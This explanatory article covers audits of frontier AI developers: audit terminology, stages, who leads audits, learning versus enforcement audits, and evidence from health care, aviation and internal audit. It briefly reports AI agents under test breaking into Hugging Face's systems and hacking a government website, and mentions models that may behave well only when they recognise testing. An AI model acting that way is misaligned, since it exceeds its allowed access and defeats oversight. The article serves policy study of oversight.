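# Internal, peer-led, third-party and state audits of frontier AI developers

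## What an audit of an AI developer is and who can lead it

An audit is a structured check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and drug regulators similarly inspect factories. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), undergo no comparable routine checks. Outsiders learn about the safety of these models mostly from the developers' own publications and from testers working on terms that the developers largely set. Proposals for audits differ over who should lead them: a unit inside the company, people from rival companies, an independent outside body or the state. They also differ over what an audit is for, since an auditor who wants to help a company improve will behave differently from one who wants to catch it breaking a rule.

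*Auditing large language models* (2023), an early blueprint for auditing the models behind chatbots, traces research on AI auditing to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. It also distinguishes between a narrow and a broad sense of "audit". In the narrow sense, an auditor gives a system inputs and studies its outputs. In the broad sense, the auditor also examines how the company develops its software and manages quality. The broad sense is the useful one for frontier developers, because much of what people want to know about them, such as who can copy a model or halt a release, can't be learned from a model's answers.

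### One claim, five terms

Suppose a developer states publicly that it protects its model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, to a named security standard. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Checking the developer's claim takes several different activities, and people loosely call all of them "testing" or "auditing". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that distinguish them. Contributors to this proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that test frontier models.

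An evaluation measures or characterises some property. For example, a security team might spend two weeks trying to copy a model's weights and then report how far it got. The result does not establish whether the developer has met the standard it committed to, because that standard may require much more than resisting that one team.

Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. If a developer says that only forty employees can read the model's weights, an assessor can pull the access list from the storage system and count the names on it.

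An audit usually draws on both. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It aims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. For the weights, the auditor would go through the standard requirement by requirement, using the attempted theft, the access list and interviews with engineers as evidence on each.

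Each of those requirements yields a finding. ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, defines a finding as the result of evaluating evidence against criteria, which indicates conformity or nonconformity (2018 edition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit findings*). The word "nonconforming" alone gives a company little to act on, so auditors traditionally write a finding in four parts, which Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists as criteria, condition, effect and cause. For example, an invented finding on the weights could read: "Two people must approve every new copy (criterion), but one research cluster held a copy that an engineer had made alone (condition). One stolen password would therefore have been enough to take the model (effect). The gap arose because the approval tool did not cover that cluster (cause)."

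Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. If one auditor concludes that the model weights are secure after reading the security policy, and another concludes the same after a month with the logs, readers should trust the second conclusion much more. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) borrows two grades of assurance from the existing audit professions. Reasonable assurance needs sufficient and appropriate evidence, while limited assurance is what an auditor can offer after fewer procedures or with restricted access. The paper also cites a case near the weaker end, METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Brundage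 and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier developers with four AI Assurance Levels. At the top level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

### The steps of an audit

Audits in most industries follow a similar order. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, the stages in ISO 19011 run from initiating and preparing an audit, through carrying it out, to following it up. ISO issued a fourth edition of the guideline in 2026. For an AI developer, it helps to divide the process into smaller stages.

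An audit begins with criteria for what the developer ought to be doing. These can come from law, an international standard, industry practice or the developer's own promises. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. This is one reason why *Auditing large language models* distinguishes compliance audits, which compare conduct with a fixed rule, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works to identify and control its risks. The paper argues that compliance audits alone are not enough while the rules are so unsettled. The weights example is an easy case because the developer has named its standard, but a promise that a model is "honest" would be much harder to audit.

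An audit's scope is the systems, sites, risks and period it covers. An audit that examined the weights of every released model but left out an unreleased one could produce a clean result that is true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let companies meet commitments in form but not in substance, and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more.

The auditor then needs access. For a model, this can range from sending queries through the ordinary interface ("black-box" access) to a full view of the weights, architecture and training data ("white-box" access). An auditor of the weights claim may not need to see the weights, but does need storage logs, incident reports and some hours with the engineers. Access also includes time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models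 can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation and ultimately had four days to do it.

Once auditors have access, they gather evidence. *Audit evidence*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives ISO's 2018 definition, which limits evidence to records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. An engineer's assurance that nobody could copy the weights counts for little until the auditor can check it. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between whether a control would work as designed and whether it works in practice. A rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights may be well designed, but to learn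 whether staff follow it, the auditor has to take a sample of actual copies and look for the approvals.

The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria, drafts the findings and shows them to the company for a reply. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions at defined points in the process. Its objections would be recorded so that later readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. The company's role needs limits, because if it could negotiate every sentence, it would in effect be co-writing the report.

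Under the same proposal, the auditor then writes a report covering the audit's scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and recommended fixes. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator receive the full report. The public receives a summary, which the auditor attests is fair.

Of the steps in an audit, outsiders hear least about follow-up. Gomez and colleagues illustrate it with an invented finding, rated medium, that a company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to reconstruct what happened, because routine deletion removes the rest. The recommendation is to keep flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. It is listed with management's response, a named owner and a due date, and the auditor needs evidence of the repair before closing the finding. Conclusions also go out of date,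 so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. If the developer moved its model weights to a new data centre, for example, last year's conclusion about them would need to be reviewed.

### Model, system and organisation

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three layers that an audit can examine. A model audit examines what dangerous things the trained model can do, whether the developer's tests measure this properly, and whether the model's refusals hold when someone tries hard to get around them. A system audit examines the technical arrangements around the model, such as access controls, logging, monitoring for misuse and incident response. A governance audit examines who in the organisation decides on a release, what the board is told, and whether anyone can stop a launch.

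The claim about weights belongs mainly to the system layer. No model audit could settle it, because a model's refusal of dangerous requests doesn't make it any harder for a thief to copy. Governance also matters if, for example, an executive can waive the standard when a deadline is near.

According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about models go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways past safeguards. Findings about governance last longest and cost least to obtain, but they may not match what happens on the machines. They give the example of Equifax, the US credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, so an auditor who looked only at the paperwork could have passed it, but investigators found that it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

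Other authors define the types and scope of audits differently. *Auditing large language models* also includes governance and model audits, but its third layer covers applications built on a model, often by other firms. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists five kinds of audit, including separate ones for the design of training runs and for security. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that audits should cover the whole development process, because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways nobody can detect in the finished model. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole, partly because a model can do harm even if it is never released outside the company. That seems the right default for frontier developers, because a sound audit of one layer can still leave the overall risk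 unknown.

Much of what an auditor would check at these companies comes from the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it applies at each capability level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Manheim and colleagues described it in 2024, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Such frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. If tests indicate that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, for instance, the framework may commit the developer to tighter security for the weights and stronger filters on the model's answers. Gomez and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, recent models had crossed such thresholds and triggered stronger protections.

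A framework turns a general promise of care into conditions that someone can check, but the developer being audited writes those conditions itself. Brundage and colleagues note that verifying a company's claims has limited value if the claims are trivial, so they would have auditors apply outside standards as well. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that, as of late 2025, anyone's assurance work covered even whether developers complied with their own frameworks.

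### Four possible leaders

ISO's vocabulary, as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, divides external audits into second-party audits, by customers and others with an interest in the organisation, and third-party audits, by independent bodies, including government agencies. For AI developers, it is better to treat state audits separately, because a public authority can have legal powers that no private auditor has. Audits by rival developers also need a separate category, because rivals have an interest in the developer they audit, but it differs from a customer's.

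| Who leads | What it knows | What it can compel | Whom it answers to | Who sees its report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit unit | The company's systems, staff and earlier findings | Whatever the board's mandate grants it inside the company | The board | Management and the board |
| Rival developers (peer review) | How to build frontier models, and where the work tends to go wrong | Nothing beyond what the companies have agreed | The companies that sent the reviewers, and any body that organises the review | Whoever the agreement names |
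| An outside body (third-party audit) | Testing methods, and comparisons across several developers | What its contract grants, unless a law adds to it | Its own board and funders, sometimes the auditee as its client | The auditee; often the public, after redactions |
| The state (inspection) | The law, reports from across the industry, sometimes secret intelligence | Documents, entry and penalties, as far as statute allows | Government, legislature and courts | The authority; the public where law or policy provides for it |

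Audits led by an outside body depend more than the other kinds on the detailed terms of the agreement. Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from within, and OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The rules on publication are somewhat less restrictive. According to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A government could strengthen the position of private auditors by licensing them and requiring developers to use them. State inspections can also be made public. Manheim and colleagues point to the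 US Food and Drug Administration, which inspects drug makers regularly and publishes the results.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach prompted a wave of admissions that AI models had misbehaved in similar ways, including by hacking an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", an allegation that no court has yet ruled on.

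The breach happened during a test, so a check limited to the products a developer sells could easily have missed where control failed. Investigators also needed the company's cooperation to find out what had happened. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, and Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would expand their work with outside evaluators, including some embedded inside the company. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document. NPR reports that it included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. In November, OpenAI named four organisations that would assess it. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;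 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers objected that the access offered fell well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

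## Audits for learning and audits for enforcement

Access only partly determines what an auditor learns, though it has been the focus of the argument over OpenAI's outside assessors. A frontier developer has more code, logs and internal messages than an outsider could read in months. Its staff often know where the weak points are, but whether they tell the auditor depends on what they expect the auditor to do with the information.

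An audit for learning relies on people saying what they know so that the company can improve. An audit for enforcement establishes whether the company has broken a rule and imposes consequences if it has. Suppose an engineer has made an unapproved copy of the model weights. If the auditor reports only to a security team that wants to repair the approval tool, the engineer has some reason to explain how it happened. If the auditor reports to an authority that can fine the company, a lawyer will probably sit in on the interview and the engineer will volunteer nothing. The measurements may be much the same in both kinds of audit. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, observe that health-care audits meant to support doctors can use similar processes to those that hold doctors to account, and that the difference lies in the ethos.

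### When a firm complies and when it owns up

Enforcement works through deterrence. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm *c*, an authority has a probability *p* of detecting that the safeguard is missing, and the penalty is *F*. A firm that cares only about money complies when

*c* < *p* × *F*.

If the safeguard costs $30 million and the probability of detection is 0.2, the penalty must exceed $150 million. If better inspections raise the probability to 0.4, the penalty only has to exceed $75 million. *F* should include the fine and everything else the firm loses when the authority catches it, such as losses from a delayed release or departing customers.

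The formula treats *p* as fixed, but *p* depends partly on what staff tell inspectors. If a heavier penalty makes staff more guarded and *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty needed doubles to $300 million, which gives staff even more reason to keep quiet.

Learning depends on a separate condition, for candour. A firm reveals a problem when

*H* > *q* × *L*,

where *H* is the value of the help it expects, *q* is the added chance that telling the auditor leads to exposure, and *L* is the loss if it does. If a reviewer's advice is worth $1 million and exposure would cost $50 million, the firm will speak up only if it puts the added chance of exposure below 2%. Confidentiality lowers *q*, while immunity from penalties lowers *L*. A more expert reviewer raises *H*. Individual employees make their own version of this calculation, usually on worse terms, since the company gets most of the help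 and the employee may lose a job.

The same reasoning applies before any auditor arrives, when a firm decides whether to look for problems at all. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), an analysis of self-auditing under US environmental law, points out that investigating a problem may make a regulator more likely to detect it, or at least that firms may believe so. For example, a disgruntled employee may learn of the discovery and act on it.

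The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to change this calculation in 1995. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, its Audit Policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 violators that had not used it. It found that companies tended to use the policy for reporting lapses rather than for more serious violations of permits or emission limits. One possible reason is that the waived fine is only part of *L* when the violation could also bring lawsuits or expensive repairs.

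Researchers disagree about whether the threat of inspection makes companies more forthcoming. The comparison of 551 companies with 551 others found no evidence that it did. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) concluded that regulators must devote substantial resources to enforcement before firms will take part in self-policing. Theory supports this conclusion, since a reduced penalty is worth little to a firm that doesn't expect to be caught. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) similarly concludes from an economic model of the policy that self-policing saves some of the cost of inspections but can't replace them, because the deterrent has to remain credible.

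### A worked example with 20 problems

In an example with invented numbers, a firm knows of 20 safety problems. It tells a confidential reviewer about 16 of them, and the reviewer finds 1 of the others. Nobody can force the firm to act, and it fixes about 10 of the 17. If the firm instead faces an inspector with enforcement powers, it discloses only 4 problems, but the inspector searches harder and finds 8 more, and the firm has to fix all 12.

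| | Confidential review | Enforcing inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the firm admits | 16 | 4 |
| Further problems the auditor finds | 1 | 8 |
| Share of known problems that the firm fixes | 60% | 100% |
| Problems fixed | about 10 | 12 |
| Problems left | about 10 | 8 |

The confidential reviewer learns more, but the inspector gets more problems fixed. For the confidential review to lead to more fixes than the inspection, the firm would have to fix more than 12 of the 17 problems the reviewer found, or about 71%. Anyone who proposes a confidential audit should therefore be able to say what will happen to its findings after the review ends.

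The result also depends on how good the inspector is. Here the inspector finds 8 of the 16 problems that the firm tried to hide. If the inspector found only 5, the firm would fix only 9 problems, and the confidential review would lead to more fixes even at 60%. Finding half may be realistic for visible problems, such as missing fire doors. It seems optimistic for a frontier developer, where a problem may be a carelessly run test or a warning in a private message.

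A count of problems also gives each one equal weight. If the firm admits only trivial problems, as the EPA's experience suggests it might, reviewers could learn of 16 problems and still miss the most important one.

### What audits achieve when they aim to help

Health care has tested the learning approach far more thoroughly than any other field. In "audit and feedback", somebody measures how often doctors or nurses follow recommended practice, for example in prescribing, and shows them the results. The method is based on the idea that professionals want to do well but often don't realise they are falling short.

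*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 140 randomised trials of the method. The main analysis excluded trials at high risk of bias and covered 82 comparisons from 49 studies. The median improvement in compliance with desired practice was 4.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points. With the median improvement, a clinic where 60% of prescriptions followed the guidelines would reach about 64% after feedback. Few trials measured whether patients got better, and those that did gave low-quality evidence.

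The latest update, Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), covers 292 trials from searches up to June 2020. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Across 177 studies that compared feedback with a control group, the median improvement was 2.7 points. In a meta-analysis that gave more weight to larger samples, the mean improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade. The medians don't confirm this, because they fell from 4.3 points in the earlier review to 2.7 in the update, and the two reviews calculated them differently. Both reviews suggest a small to moderate improvement that varies greatly from case to case.

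The effect of feedback depends partly on how people deliver it. Cochrane found larger effects when recipients saw data about their own practice rather than their team's, and when they were compared with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all peers had no significant effect. It also helped if a respected local colleague was involved, if people could discuss the results and if they left with an action plan. Both reviews found that feedback had a larger effect where performance was initially poor. Ivers and colleagues associated repeated feedback with larger effects in 2012, but the update associated it with smaller ones.

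Two trials that Ivers and Foy describe show how much an audit's effect depends on the task. In West Yorkshire, England, researchers gave general practices quarterly reports ranking them against one another, along with advice and computerised support. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but the same package did not improve diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do. In rural China, hospitals reviewed antibiotic prescriptions for children at monthly meetings and asked the heaviest prescribers to explain themselves. Within six months, the antibiotic prescribing rate for respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in hospitals without the programme. The Chinese programme also included training and education for parents, so the fall can't all be attributed to the meetings. Still, people who have to justify their decisions to colleagues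 are under pressure even if they don't face a fine.

Audits of this sort can have side effects. *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* contrasts them with financial incentives and describes reports of harmful consequences as virtually non-existent. Ivers and Foy, however, cite a study in which endoscopists gamed their figures after receiving feedback, and they note that feedback programmes rarely measure what might be getting worse elsewhere. This may partly explain why so few harms are reported.

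These trials can't supply the 60% in the worked example, because they measure changes in everyday practice, not the share of audit findings that an organisation fixes. They also involve large numbers of clinicians doing similar tasks, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and their most serious failures may be rare. The advice on delivery seems easier to transfer. A finding sent to the engineer who runs the approval tool, with a specific fix and somebody to discuss it with, will probably achieve more than a general criticism of the company's security culture.

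### What inspections achieve

There is much less evidence on checking health-care organisations against outside standards. For *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016) searched for controlled studies published up to June 2015 and found two.

One was a randomised trial involving 20 public hospitals in South Africa. Over two years, inspected hospitals raised their average compliance with accreditation standards from 48% to 78%, while the control hospitals stayed at 43%. But only one of the nine inspected hospitals achieved accreditation during the study. Quality of care improved much less than compliance, with a median gain of 2.4 points across eight indicators, and some indicators got worse.

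The second study followed infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, in English hospitals before and after an inspection programme began. Infections were already falling, and inspections didn't speed up the decline. Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as very low, so neither can show whether inspections work.

A later experiment gives a better test of enforcement. Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023), in *Randomized Regulation*, point out that both earlier studies combined inspection with extra support, so neither tested inspections backed by sanctions alone. Working with Kenya's health ministry, they divided all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get a new inspection regime. Every facility received the safety checklist in advance. Government inspectors then scored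 facilities on it. Low scores led to warnings or closure, while facilities with high scores could expect fewer visits.

The average facility's score in the inspected markets rose by 0.49 standard deviations, without financial help from the programme. Private facilities improved more than public ones, and patients did not pay more on average. Bedoya and colleagues compare this with SafeCare, a programme of mentoring and supervision. A trial of SafeCare in Tanzania raised scores by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for similar private facilities in Kenya. SafeCare also cost at least 26 times as much per facility. A trial in Nigeria found no effect after one year.

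That is substantial evidence in favour of enforcement, although Bedoya and colleagues had no data on whether fewer patients died or caught infections. The Kenyan result is also partly due to inspectors checking things that are easy to see, such as whether a clinic has sterile needles. The largest gains were in infrastructure, equipment and supplies. English inspections of general practices, which produce ratings, have a weaker record on prescribing, which is harder to see. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* found no overall link between inspections and prescribing indicators from 2014 to 2019, because small changes in practices with different ratings cancelled each other out.

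Enforcement therefore seems to work best where an inspector can see a breach without help, and candour becomes more valuable as problems get harder to see. An inspector can use a checklist to verify whether a frontier developer has published its safety framework or limited access to its model weights, and an authority could penalise failures directly. To learn whether the developer's researchers trust their own tests for dangerous capabilities, an auditor will mostly have to ask them. A later section covers randomised workplace inspections, which give further evidence on visible problems.

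### Responsive regulation

A regulator can move between these approaches, and Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to do so in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases begin and end. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and the top is suspending or revoking the firm's licence.

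The regulator normally starts with persuasion and goes no further if the firm cooperates and repairs the problem. If the firm stalls or deceives, the regulator moves towards tougher sanctions, then eases off when the firm changes its behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that punishing every firm destroys the goodwill of those that want to comply, while trusting every firm invites the rest to exploit the regulator. They also argued that the possibility of severe sanctions makes persuasion more effective, because both sides know what follows if talks fail.

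In the candour condition, the pyramid makes the loss *L* depend mainly on how a firm responds to a problem rather than on its disclosure of one. A developer that reported an unapproved copy of its weights and deleted it could expect a conversation with the regulator. If a second copy turned up, the regulator might order an outside review, and if the company had falsified its logs, it could face a fine or a ban on deploying the model. Kenya's inspection regime was partly similar, with consequences ranging from less frequent visits to immediate closure.

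The scheme requires a regulator with repeated contact with each firm and enough expertise to distinguish real repairs from a show of cooperation. The regulator also needs penalties of intermediate severity. If its only serious power is to shut a company down, the company may reasonably doubt that the regulator will ever use that power. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, starting at the lowest level may take too long. A regulator could handle such cases by deciding in advance that certain findings, such as evidence that a model is acting outside its developer's control, go straight to the upper levels.

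### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation separates learning from enforcement by assigning them to different organisations. In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a programme for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation, and in August it agreed that NASA, which does not regulate aviation, would receive and analyse the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the current rules.

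Each report comes with a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. Staff remove other identifying details before NASA shares its findings with the FAA and the industry. The FAA promises not to ask who was involved and not to use the reports in enforcement. Reports of accidents or crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names included.

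Filing a report can also spare the sender a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The sender must show that they filed within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the sender in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years. If the sender meets these conditions, the FAA waives the fine or certificate suspension but can still record a violation.

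These limits are enforced. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the US National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling against an airman. He lost the protection because his conduct, though not deliberate, did not count as inadvertent either.

Changes in Danish law provide a rough test of how much confidentiality affects incident reporting. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Parliament responded with a law, in force from August 2001, that made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports and protected people from prosecution based on what they had filed. A paper published by ICAO,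 the United Nations aviation agency, describes a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years. Dekker and Laursen found more widely that reports rose sharply when systems became confidential and fell or stopped when courts threatened to expose contributors. The changes in both directions are what we would expect from the candour condition, but none of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights.

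*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI companies from aviation and from nuclear power, whose operators review one another's plants in confidence. Copying NASA's aviation reporting system directly would be difficult because there are so few frontier AI developers. Removing a pilot's name can hide who filed a report because there are so many pilots, but a description of an unusual AI incident could identify the company, and perhaps the team. NASA's system also mainly protects individuals. The FAA has a separate programme, described in its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), for manufacturers and other approved companies that disclose their own apparent breaches. AI developers would probably need both kinds of programme, since an engineer may want to report something that the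 company would rather not disclose.

### Does confidentiality shield negligence?

Critics can object that confidential audits protect companies that ignore the findings. A company could tell its reviewers about a dangerous weakness, receive their advice and do nothing, while customers and the public remain unaware. If somebody later got hurt, the company might cite the review as evidence of its good intentions. Voluntary schemes also miss organisations that don't want to be reviewed, a problem Flodgren and colleagues raise about health care.

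Defenders reply that confidentiality should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. The FAA can still act on a violation it discovers through its own work, and deliberate or criminal acts get no protection. Secrecy also keeps less from the public than it appears to, because much of the information would not have been disclosed otherwise. In the worked example, neither the inspector nor the public ever learns of 8 problems.

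The reply is sound on disclosure, but it does not deal with a company that learns of a problem and doesn't fix it. In the example, the reviewer knows of roughly 7 problems that the firm leaves unfixed. A deadline would help. The reviewers could keep a finding confidential for, say, 60 days, the period in the EPA's policy, and pass it to a regulator if the firm hadn't fixed the problem or agreed on a plan by then. Findings that pointed to immediate and severe danger would go to the regulator at once.

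A deadline makes the firm somewhat less candid, because it will hold back problems that it doubts it can fix in time. Suppose it admits 14 problems instead of 16, the reviewer still finds 1, and the firm now fixes 90% of the 15. It then repairs 13 or 14, more than under either of the original arrangements. If the firm admits only 12, it repairs just under 12 of the 13 known problems, and the scheme loses its advantage over the inspector. The problems the firm holds back are also likely to be the hardest to repair, so a regulator that relies on such a scheme would still need inspectors who can look for them.

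## Internal audit

A company that wants to find problems its staff don't disclose can start with its own auditors. They can read the logs without negotiating a contract, and the company has less reason to hide things from them than from outsiders because their findings need not reach a regulator or a court. However, their independence is less certain. An auditor who works for the head of research, for instance, will find it hard to report that their boss ignored a warning.

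### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines" model. The first line consists of the teams whose work creates a risk, and they have to manage it. The second line, typically a risk or compliance team, supports them with expertise and challenges how they handle the risk. The third line is internal audit, which, unlike the first two, is not part of management. It checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

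*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this approach to risk management to AI companies. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The research lead's staff run the tests and conclude that the model falls below the threshold. The risk team might object that the testers made little effort to draw out the model's full abilities, and ask for another round. The internal auditors would examine whether the testers followed the framework, whether the risk team had the time and skill to challenge them, and how the company handled the objection, but they would not vote on the release. If an executive overruled the risk team and nobody recorded why, the auditors would tell the board.

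A developer's safety researchers don't fit neatly into this scheme. Schuett notes that they could take on some of the risk team's duties but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advises companies against giving them that role. Researchers who build a filter against dangerous requests are also managing the risk themselves, so someone else has to judge whether the filter works.

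The three lines of defence model is popular, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps companies keep risks at an acceptable level. There is some evidence on internal audit alone. A survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But perceived risk is a weak measure, because an audit may reassure managers without making anything safer.

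Critics of the three lines of defence model in banking argue that risk teams were often too close to the people making profits and lacked the skills to challenge them. A risk team may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. These weaknesses could be worse at a frontier developer, where few people outside the research teams can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

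### Schuett's case for internal audit

In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that some failures in safety practices will go unnoticed unless a developer deliberately looks for them. His main example is testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer may never test for a particular capability, so auditors could question how it chooses its tests and find out what its rivals test for. The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it, so auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge generous interpretations. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to real-world behaviour. To assess how reliable the results are, auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones. Auditors with the technical skills could also run experiments to find out whether a model behaves well only because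 it recognises that it is being tested.

Safety frameworks raise a similar problem. A framework may commit a developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would cost so much that staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is treating the framework as a mere formality.

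Internal audit would also help the board, because outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In the three lines model, a chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports how far the board can trust that assessment.

Schuett also proposes that internal audit act as a contact point for whistleblowers, although this is not one of its usual roles. In his example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors could take the concern to the board without sending sensitive details outside the company.

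Schuett lists three limits of internal audit. First, it slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a developer's interest, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But auditors checking controls on catastrophic risks might well have missed those mistakes. Second, senior managers can gain control over internal audit through informal influence. Third, its value depends on individual auditors, few of whom know both AI and auditing. Schuett believes the benefits outweigh these limits, but he doesn't want to rely on developers adopting internal audit voluntarily and thinks regulation may eventually have to require it.

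### Four design choices

Schuett left open how a developer should set up an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues take up that question and examine four choices.

An internal audit team can examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Model audits need scarce specialists and can hold up a release. Audits of the surrounding systems can use established IT auditing methods and mostly happen outside the release process. Governance audits rely largely on interviews and documents. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three the most durable and most expensive option, and suggest that companies build towards it over time. Since outside evaluators already test many models before release, a new audit team would probably add most by starting with systems and governance.

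The company must also decide who does the audit work. Its own employees know the systems and can track repairs for years, but outsiders may dismiss their conclusions because the company is assessing itself. An auditor recruited from a safety team may also have to check controls they helped design, so there should be a waiting period before they take on such work. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to sensitive data outside the company. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement led by an internal chief audit executive, who brings in specialists where needed and can keep the most sensitive material with the company's own auditors.

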